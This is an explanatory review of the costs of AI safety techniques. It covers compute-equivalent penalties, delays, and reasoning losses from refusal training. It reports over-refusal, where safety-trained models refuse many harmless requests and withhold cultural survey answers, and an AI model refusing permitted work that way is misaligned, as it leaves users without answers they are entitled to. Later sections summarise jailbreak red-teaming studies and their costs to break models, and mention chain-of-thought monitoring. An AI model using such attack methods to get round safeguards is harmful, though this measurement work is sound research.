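Removing a dangerous skill is a cost to the extent that it affects people the developer wanted to serve. An attacker's loss is the safety gain, so counting it as a cost would make every successful removal look costly. But the same knowledge often has both legitimate and harmful uses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give the example of vaccines, whose manufacture overlaps with making biological weapons. Their method, GRAM, puts knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and other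 fields into separate modules, which a developer can switch on for some users and off for others. An average over all users would hide the difference between a vetted laboratory, which would lose little or nothing, and a virologist without clearance, who would lose a great deal.

Removing dangerous knowledge can also weaken useful skills that depend on it. *Position* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should be compared with one that never saw the data. If the data also taught the model something useful, the unlearned model should lose that too. This comparison is a good test of whether the removal worked, but the cost has to be measured against the model before unlearning, because the developer still ends up with a weaker product. The model that never saw the data shows how much of that cost was unavoidable.

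### Counting the cost in computing power

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. A 3-point loss may mean a few careless slips on a school mathematics test, but may equal a year's progress on a test of research problems. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use computing power, or compute, as a common unit. They apply a technique to a model trained with an amount of compute C, measure its new performance, and estimate how much compute, C′, a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. They devised this measure for techniques that improve performance, but it also works for safety techniques that reduce performance, which have a gain below 1.

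Leike proposed a similar measure based on the compute a model uses to answer. If the aligned model needs T% more compute to match the untreated model, the tax is T%. A model that always has to write two answers and submit the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the untreated model would have written one of those four anyway, so the extra compute is 30%.

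In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied the training version to three ways of keeping biology out of a small model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter deleted the biology articles from the training data. A strict filter also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their own method, SGTM, steered biology into a small set of the model's parameters during training and then set those parameters to zero. They also trained untreated models of four sizes and, for each group of subjects, fitted the curve loss = α × C^(−β), where C is training compute and loss measures how badly a model predicts text. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an untreated model would have needed to reach the same loss as a treated one. In the table, a penalty of 5% means that an untreated model would have needed only 95% of the compute used to train the treated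 model.

| Subject of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Biology, the target | 95% | 96% | 99% |

The penalty for SGTM could be 5%, 38% or 99%, depending on which row a researcher reports. The 99% is the method's intended effect, while the 38% is the figure a hospital or a chemical company should ask about. The filters have negative penalties because all the models trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered models used the steps saved on biology to train on more text about other subjects.

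The extra compute needed to make up for a penalty is larger than the penalty itself. A model with a penalty of p performs only as well as an untreated model trained with a fraction 1 − p of the compute, so it needs p/(1 − p) more compute to catch up, if the same proportion holds for larger runs. A 5% penalty requires about 5% more compute, a 38% penalty requires 61% more, and a 99% penalty requires 100 times as much in total. Papers report this quantity in different forms. Roland and colleagues give the ratio C′/C, so a result of 0.95 is a 5% penalty. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data and report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine for their largest model, which means that it predicted medical text only as well as an untreated model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

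Compute is a better unit than points because it accounts for how hard each further point is to gain, and because it has a price. The compute figure still depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's training was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute for following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests. The figure can also depend on the size of the model, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute. In Rathi and Radford's experiments the slowdown grew as models got larger, so a figure from a small model could be badly wrong for a large one.

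Some losses from a safety technique can't sensibly be measured in compute. For example, a model that has learned to refuse a kind of question may still refuse it when given more time to think. Developers should report these losses separately, as the share of legitimate requests affected.

### Converting compute into time

A developer worried about competitors may care more about how far behind a technique would put it. The answer depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this after placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Single benchmarks are little use for long-run comparisons, since the best models soon score close to 100%. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

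score = σ(a × (m − d)),

where m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

They then separated the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, capability rose on average by 0.168 for every unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. At the frontier, better algorithms added another 0.297 a year. Achieving that yearly gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. Each year, developers therefore need roughly a sixth of the compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

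After t years, then, the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 6^t. A technique that needs a fraction x more training compute is offset when 6^t = 1 + x, which gives a delay of

t = ln(1 + x) / ln 6 years.

A technique that needs 10% more compute causes a delay of about 19 days, and one that needs 100% more causes a delay of about 4.6 months. The developer's lag behind a competitor that skips the technique stays the same from year to year, as long as the percentage of extra compute is the same for each new model.

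The formula assumes that the technique raises compute use by the same proportion at every scale, and that new algorithms help treated and untreated models equally. It also assumes that the tax falls on general capability, because the sixfold figure describes general capability rather than a specific area such as knowledge of chemistry. The figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. At 50, doubling the compute causes a delay of about two months. At 1, algorithms aren't improving, and a developer that waits never catches up. Their data end in 2025, and if algorithms have improved faster since then, the delays are shorter.

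The formula also holds the developer's compute fixed, but in reality it grows. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year from compute and algorithms together. Doubling compute adds about 0.12 units, which is equivalent to a lag of about two and a half months at that rate. A developer with spare chips could avoid even this lag by training for longer or on more machines. These figures exclude the time-to-deployment tax, which can easily be larger. OpenAI once needed three months to align a pretrained model, which is far longer than a 19-day lag.

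### Costs that recur with every answer

A developer pays for training once, but a program that checks the model's answers adds cost every time someone uses the model. Added compute and added delay are separate costs. A monitor that reads the answer as the model writes it uses compute without delaying the user, while one that must approve the finished answer adds its full running time to the wait. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* lists added delay and complexity as the main drawbacks of external guards, though these leave the model's own abilities unchanged.

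Hosting models can cost more than generating their answers. Suppose a developer wants to offer five versions of a model, each with different dangerous skills removed. Filtering the training data separately for each version means training and hosting five models, although each answer costs no more than usual. In the experiments of Roland and colleagues, GRAM provided all five versions from one model, using the compute of a single training run, but the layers that hold the modules used up to 10% more parameters for each answer. Comparing only the cost per answer would favour filtering because it would leave out training and hosting, which make up most of the total cost.

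How large a tax a developer can accept depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. An AI system doing alignment research inside a company doesn't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget.

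OpenAI's work on monitoring chains of thought describes another recurring cost, the monitorability tax. A developer can sometimes match a large model's performance with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning, but it may need more compute in total, and the tax is that extra compute. If the cost of each word is proportional to a model's size, a model half as large that writes three times as much costs 1.5 times as much to run, a tax of 50%. The monitor also has more to read, which adds to the cost, though the smaller model was probably cheaper to train. The calculation works only where the smaller model can match the larger one. On harder tasks it may fail however long it reasons, and the developer then has to give up some performance or some ability to monitor.

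## What the measured costs have been

Measured losses in performance from safety training range from undetectable to more than half of a model's reasoning score. Much of this variation comes from how researchers trained for safety, and some from what they chose to test.

### History: 2021 to 2023

The earliest results, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), came from mild measures such as putting instructions and examples in the prompt. The benefits grew with model size, and large models performed as well as before. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any loss in performance was likely to be small.

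RLHF changes a model's weights. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that it lowered the general performance of small models but improved that of large models on almost all the language tests. It also combined well with training in specialized skills such as Python coding. The performance of OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the same period, fell on some tests.

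In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a clear tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first trained it to follow instructions, then had it write several answers to each prompt, kept the answer that a reward model scored highest, trained it on those answers and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so whether the training helped or hurt on that test depended on when it stopped.

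They then compared remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and training a small add-on instead of the whole model. All of these reduced the loss of capability, but also the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF worked best. If θ₀ are the old weights and θ the new ones, the averaged model has weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where α is between 0 and 1. Varying α gives a trade-off curve from one training run, and this curve was better than nearly all the others. Mixing in pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, though that was still only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

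Using a different α for the lower, middle and upper layers improved the curve further. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, this raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93. Both gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tax remained.

Averaging has worked less well as a remedy for the side effects of refusal training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and found that it brought the instruction-following score back up from 57.3 to 61.7, but lowered the score on StrongReject, which tests responses to harmful requests, from 90.5 to 66.7. Averaging mostly moved the model back along the frontier towards its untreated version.

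### Larger losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured much larger losses in reasoning models. They took three models that other groups had built from the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen and trained each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two such sets. In DirectRefusal, each answer is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other set was a sample from SafeChain, with long chains of reasoning generated by a larger DeepSeek model.

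The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, followed by the percentage of 1,000 unseen harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Stage | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek32B | LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.4, 16.7 | 40.4, 16.7 | 40.4, 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6, 60.4 | 55.6, 50.7 | 49.5, 29.5 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4, 0.8 | 40.4, 6.3 | 34.8, 1.2 |
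| Then SafeChain | 51.5, 30.8 | 54.5, 42.1 | 41.4, 30.5 |

Reasoning training made every model more accurate and more harmful. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all of the harm, but it also reduced each model's GPQA accuracy to no better than that of the Qwen model it came from. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1-32B's average accuracy fell from 63.4 to 32.5.

SafeChain reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal did, but it also improved safety less. With LIMO32B, accuracy fell by 8 points and the share of harmful responses rose slightly. SafeChain's developers had reported that it could even improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. Chance could explain part of SafeChain's accuracy loss, because some of the tests are small. GPQA has 198 questions here, and one of the mathematics tests has 30, so a 10-point loss on it for s1.1-32B amounts to three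 problems. DirectRefusal cut the same model's score on the 500-question mathematics test from 91.6 to 48.8, a drop too large to be due to chance.

These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose, because the models trained only on safety examples after they had learned to reason, with no mathematics or science mixed in. DeepSeek describes a final training stage for R1 that works on safety and reasoning together.

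### Why refusals can damage mathematics

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each next word in an example more probable. If the model gave a word probability p, the loss on that word is −ln p. The loss is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, so most of the adjustment comes from words to which the model gave a low probability.

In an example written by another model, many of the words have little to do with safety and instead reflect that model's phrasing and way of setting out an argument. A model that learns to imitate them can drift from habits its own reasoning depended on. DirectRefusal also trains the model on a thousand examples that contain only a few words of reasoning, so the model may reason too briefly when it does algebra.

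DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point of accuracy after training on SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a closely related model. Huang and colleagues conjectured that familiar text does less damage, and this result hints that they are right. But the training also reduced harmful answers less in DeepSeek32B than in s1.1-32B, so perhaps it changed DeepSeek32B less.

### Three attempts to lower the tax

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the conjecture by having the model rewrite each reasoning trace and answer from the safety data in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or talked about the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. Then they fine-tuned the model as usual.

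One experiment compared original and rewritten safety training data on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, using three safety datasets. The clearest result came from R1-ACT, where the average safety score was 98.4 with or without rewriting. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.8 before safety training, 21.1 after training on the original data and 42.3 after training on the rewritten data. Rewriting therefore reduced the loss in reasoning accuracy from about 37 points to about 16.

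With DirectRefusal, rewriting raised accuracy from 18.5 to 48.7 but lowered average safety from 99.5 to 96.3. Nearly all of that drop came from the jailbreak test WildJailbreak, where the score fell from 98.8 to 91.2. Similarly, s1.1-32B's reasoning score rose from 47.0 to 60.1 while its WildJailbreak score fell from 91.6 to 82.0. A developer would recover some of the reasoning by accepting weaker protection against jailbreaks. With STAR-1, the remaining dataset, accuracy rose less, from 40.7 to 44.1, but harmful answers on one test fell from 17.1% to 4.8%.

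A further experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the explanation. They kept the number of training examples at 600 and increased the share that were rewritten from 0% to 100%. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's mathematical answers became more like those it gave before safety training.

**Keeping safety updates away from general ability.** *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* leaves the examples alone and changes the training step. Each step moves the model's weights in some direction, chosen to reduce the loss on safety examples. The same movement can raise the loss on other tasks. The method, called OGPSA, works as follows:

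1. It takes a small set of general examples, about 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness in the main experiments on preference training.
2. It calculates the gradient for each set, which is the direction in which a change of weights affects that ability most.
3. It turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, u₁ and u₂.
4. From each safety gradient g it subtracts the part that lies along them, leaving g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂.
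5. Every few steps it calculates the general gradients again, because they change as the model does.

In two dimensions, if the safety step is (3, 4) and general ability depends on the first coordinate, the method takes the step (0, 4). This protection of general ability is exact only for very small steps and only for the chosen examples.

The results differ by model and by training method. With Llama 3.1-8B and direct preference optimization, ordinary safety training cut the average of six general tests from 49.3 to 40.4, and OGPSA brought it back to 49.2. Average safety was about the same under both, at 72.9 and 73.8, but the StrongReject score fell from 97.7 to 85.9 while the XSTest score rose from 81 to 95. With Qwen2.5-7B and the same kind of training, all four safety scores and four of the six general scores improved. With Qwen and fine-tuning on example answers, all six general scores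 improved, but two of the four safety scores got worse.

The paper also reports an "average gain", which rose from 33.91% to 39.06% in that last case. This is the average percentage change across ten safety and general tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. The score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, went from 0.79% to 3.61%, which alone adds about 8 points to the average. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would have fallen. Training with OGPSA also took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore replaces some of the performance tax with a development tax, though a small one compared with pretraining.

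Sun and colleagues replaced most of the imitation with reinforcement learning in SAVeR². After a warm-up on 100 examples, the model answers harmful prompts, and GPT-4o gives separate marks for whether the reasoning considers if the request is harmful, whether the whole text is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe, useful advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, although the marks depend on a language model's judgement. They leave out prompts that the model already handles easily.

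The model practises mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks in the same run. The method removes the part of a safety update that would make the reasoning worse, much as OGPSA does, but it keeps any part that would improve the reasoning, which OGPSA also removes.

On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward (PPO) reached 83.5 on safety and 62.1 on the general tests. Training on text the model wrote itself, in its own style, can't fully explain the small drop on the general tests, because PPO does the same. Removing the reasoning tasks from the run cut the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 33.7 to 30.1, and removing only the correction for conflicts cut it to 32.5.

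The average loss was small, but the full method still left the LiveCodeBench score 6 points below the 39.8 measured before any safety training. The model also became much too cautious. One version refused 47.7% of harmless requests on three tests of over-refusal, compared with 4.7% for the untreated model. This appears to be the version in the main comparison, because the two have the same safety scores. When the training also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, but average safety on two tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

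The next table summarizes the main results. For rewriting, "ordinary" means fine-tuning on the original data; for OGPSA, it means the same training without projection; and for SAVeR², it means PPO. The tests differ between methods, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Method | Performance, untreated | Ordinary | New method | Safety, untreated | Ordinary | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
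| Rewriting, R1-ACT data | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Rewriting, DirectRefusal data | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| OGPSA, Llama, preference training | 49.3 | 40.4 | 49.2 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| OGPSA, Qwen, preference training | 56.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 72.6 | 78.9 |
| OGPSA, Qwen, example answers | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek 7B | 65.5 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 83.5 | 92.8 |

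Rewriting raised performance at equal safety in the R1-ACT experiment. With DirectRefusal, it raised performance a lot but lowered safety a little, and one point on each curve is not enough to show how much of that was a real improvement. OGPSA raised performance at nearly equal safety on Llama, and raised both performance and safety on Qwen with preference training. SAVeR² raised both compared with PPO. None of the experiments measured the gain in safety at fixed performance, which is the comparison a developer with a strict performance target would want.

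### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

Safety measures can also start before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers gave the model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. It chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

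After identical post-training, the average on seven capability tests was 0.45 with the added documents and 0.49 without. Most of the loss came from two tests, ARC Easy, which fell from 0.85 to 0.74, and PIQA, which fell from 0.66 to 0.55. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would score about 0.50. The average was 0.47 when documents were added only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of training. Adding them only in the last hundredth used about a tenth as much synthetic text, and the misaligned rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

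Training each version took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained only one of each. A difference of 2 to 4 points might therefore be a real loss in performance or might come from the order of the training data. The safety effect is far too large to be explained by data order, but it was measured with multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right option is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

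Developers can also remove dangerous text from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text that could help with biological weapons before training models of the same size. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two suspicious terms and passed a simple search. In the full version of the filter, a small language model checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers replaced the deleted documents so that all the models were trained on the same amount of text.

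Models trained on data with dangerous material filtered out showed no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. They also withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the filtered material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. But a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no defense worked against retraining combined with such a passage.

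The lack of a drop in general performance is believable, because the filter removed little of the material those tests cover. It is weaker evidence that filtering has little effect on people who work in neighbouring fields. When Shilov and colleagues removed medicine and chemistry along with biology, the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry fell sharply, but its general knowledge did not. The filtered models were also much weaker than frontier models, so they had less advanced knowledge to lose.

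### A cost that general benchmarks miss

A model can keep its score on every general test and still stop answering questions people need answered. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, using 864 questions from two large opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models to answer with no stated identity, as a person of a given nationality, or as an average person from that country would.

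Only 29 of the questions were on subjects that safety training commonly targets, such as attitudes to homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless questions on subjects such as the importance of family. The paper calls this 11.5-point gap a safety tax, which is different from a drop in a test score. ALLaM-7B, a model built specially for Arabic, had the largest gap, at 37.6 points.

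The researchers tested whether the models lacked the knowledge or were withholding it by looking at the probabilities a model gave to each possible survey answer when it refused. They compared the average of those probabilities with the average human answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The withheld answers scored 0.718, and the answers the models gave scored 0.690. In one 32-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 9.3% to 35.7% over the stages of post-training, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly. Refusal training seems to have blocked the knowledge without erasing it. The model gave the answer when the researchers suppressed its internal signal for refusal.

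The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small and based on few questions. When the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the average difference disappeared. Some of the refusals may also be what the developer wanted, because there is good reason for a model not to give its own view of homosexuality. Refusals more clearly hurt somebody who asks what people in a country think. Models matched the survey answers for Palestine better than for any other country but also refused questions about it most often, so they would score highly there on a test that counts only the answers given.

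This cost is at least partly avoidable, since GPT-5 had almost no gap in refusals and was the most accurate model on the sensitive questions.

### What sets the size of the tax

Additional safety training can reduce a model's reasoning accuracy after most of the safety benefit has been gained. Xie and colleagues found that just 10 examples from DirectRefusal raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5. In a separate experiment with the same data, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. The model seems to have lost most of its reasoning accuracy in exchange for the last few points of safety. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because what looks like the same recipe with 600 examples gave 16.4% in this experiment and 29.0% in the one on rewriting.

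Training on only a few examples can still make a model less willing to answer harmless requests. After training on 10 examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, the model answered only 43.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 81.2% after training on the full set, which also includes harmless requests.

How far training moves the weights also matters. When Xie and colleagues combined rewritten data with a small trainable add-on and a lower learning rate, reasoning accuracy was 59.2, slightly above the untreated model's 57.8, and the safety score was 98.7. This is the best result in their paper, and it shows no measurable loss in reasoning. However, it is a single run, and the matching run on the original data did not change the safety scores, so there is no useful comparison. An add-on also does not prevent capability loss by itself. In *Safety Alignment as Continual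 Learning*, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 67.3 to 16.8 after two consecutive stages of safety training with one.

Training can protect only the abilities its designers include. When OGPSA used only helpfulness examples as its reference, Qwen's SimpleQA score stayed at 1.94, compared with 3.17 with only truthfulness examples and 3.35 with both. Using both also improved helpfulness. Neither reference set covered the ability to cope with deliberately misleading wording, which AdvGLUE tests. After fine-tuning on example answers, Qwen's AdvGLUE score fell from 77.6 to 69.7 with OGPSA and 69.5 without it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the remedies published by then had reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

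The evidence on model size is mixed. Bai and colleagues found a loss of capability only in small models, and under ordinary DirectRefusal training the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 lost 39 points while the 32-billion-parameter version lost 21, on slightly different tests. But Zahraei and colleagues found no significant relation between size and the gap in refusals across 17 models, and concluded that the training recipe matters more. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. In the main exception, Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The loss is small, but MMLU has so many questions that chance probably doesn't explain it.

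## How the highest attainable level of safety is measured

Training on 1,000 short refusals brought one small reasoning model's average safety score to 99.5 out of 100. Those tests found almost no failures, but a harder test might have found many more, so the score doesn't show that the model is close to its safety ceiling.

A model can get a perfect score on a safety test and still fail some requests outside it. A model that fails a share f of requests passes n randomly chosen ones in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So if a model passes all 300 requests in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The rate can be higher under attack, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

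Researchers find the ceiling by putting increasing effort into making a model safe, testing it at each stage with attacks strong enough to expose the remaining failures, and seeing where more effort stops improving safety much. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is an early example. The researchers trained models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters to judge whether film reviews were positive. They then repeatedly attacked the models with added text designed to cause mistakes, and trained them on the attacked reviews. After ten rounds, when both the smaller and larger models had more or less stopped improving, a stronger version of the attack still fooled the smaller ones about half the time and the larger ones less than 20% of the time.

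A flat curve gives the ceiling only for one method on one model. Howe and colleagues point out that each round takes more computing power for a larger model, so the small models might have done better with the same total. A different defense might also have raised safety further. A ceiling is therefore always an estimate. Building a safe system shows that the ceiling is at least that high, provided the test didn't miss failures, but breaking a system doesn't rule out a safer one.

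### The cost of an attack

Resistance to misuse is the best-measured kind of safety, because testers can attack the system themselves and usually tell whether they succeeded. But the share of attacks that succeed is a poor measure when attackers can keep trying. Cryptographers instead rate a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another only at the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts records both as failures, although the second took ten times as much effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the computation used in every part of an attack, and plot the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded against the total computation used so far. They summarize the curve by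 the amount of computation at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

In the Qwen2.5 family, an attack that uses a model's internals to search for effective text needed 20 trillion operations against the smallest model and 400 trillion against one about 15 times larger. An attack built from ready-made templates needed 8 trillion against the smallest model and 23 trillion against the larger one, where it still worked on 94% of requests within ten attempts. A sensible attacker would use the templates, so the twentyfold increase in operations for the search attack adds little protection.

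Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training failed on 75% of requests, down from 98%, when a second model rewrote the prompts to attack it. Against the search through the model's internals, its failure rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer that ran only one of these tests would misjudge the training's effect. All the models were small, and none had the separate filters that protect commercial products.

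### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated what it costs to break commercial models with their safeguards in place. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The attacks carried 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

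A jailbreak counted as universal if it got useful harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of these five domains. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked at least half the time, they tried it on 24 more. They ran the full set of 72 only for attacks that passed again.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
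|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least $14,200, if one exists |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

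cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The cost estimate assumes that the attacker screens each attack on eight requests and runs the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a true success rate of 75% and one of 85%. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten unrelated tricks. Outside biology, breaking Grok costs an estimated $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay $719 to $954 to break Grok. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

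The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, while the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. The ranking is more dependable because it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

The $14,200 figure, unlike the others, comes from searches that found no successful attack. As with the 3/n rule, the testers assume that the attacks could have contained about three successes, then calculate what finding one would cost. Grok 4.5 gets the same figure in biology, where neither search broke it. The figure therefore reflects how far the testers searched, and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is safer than Grok in biology.

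The biology results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the automated grader that decided which attacks had worked missed some that did. When people checked 600 of its decisions, they found it had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the testers did find ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. The problem seems smaller for the most secure models, since people who read 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful jailbreaks.

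Other limits affect how far the prices apply outside the test. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are more expensive but often work where fixed attacks fail.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor, and it is more useful as a floor than as a way to find the ceiling. It shows that Grok and Gemini were well below the trade-off frontier for resisting these attacks, because competitors already used better defenses in their products. Google and SpaceXAI would catch up by adopting those defenses, but this would not raise the ceiling.

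### How long experts need

Human experts can adapt to a model's replies, so the time they need to break its safeguards is a tougher measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested, but the time they needed varied widely. For one system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours.

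Luck probably can't explain a fortyfold difference, though it affects any single search. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of defense, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and to more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. The gains were mostly in areas that developers had chosen to defend. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports corresponding times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

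The two ways of testing can give different results for the same model. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A couple of months later, FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have removed the weakness, or fixed attacks may be unable to expose it.

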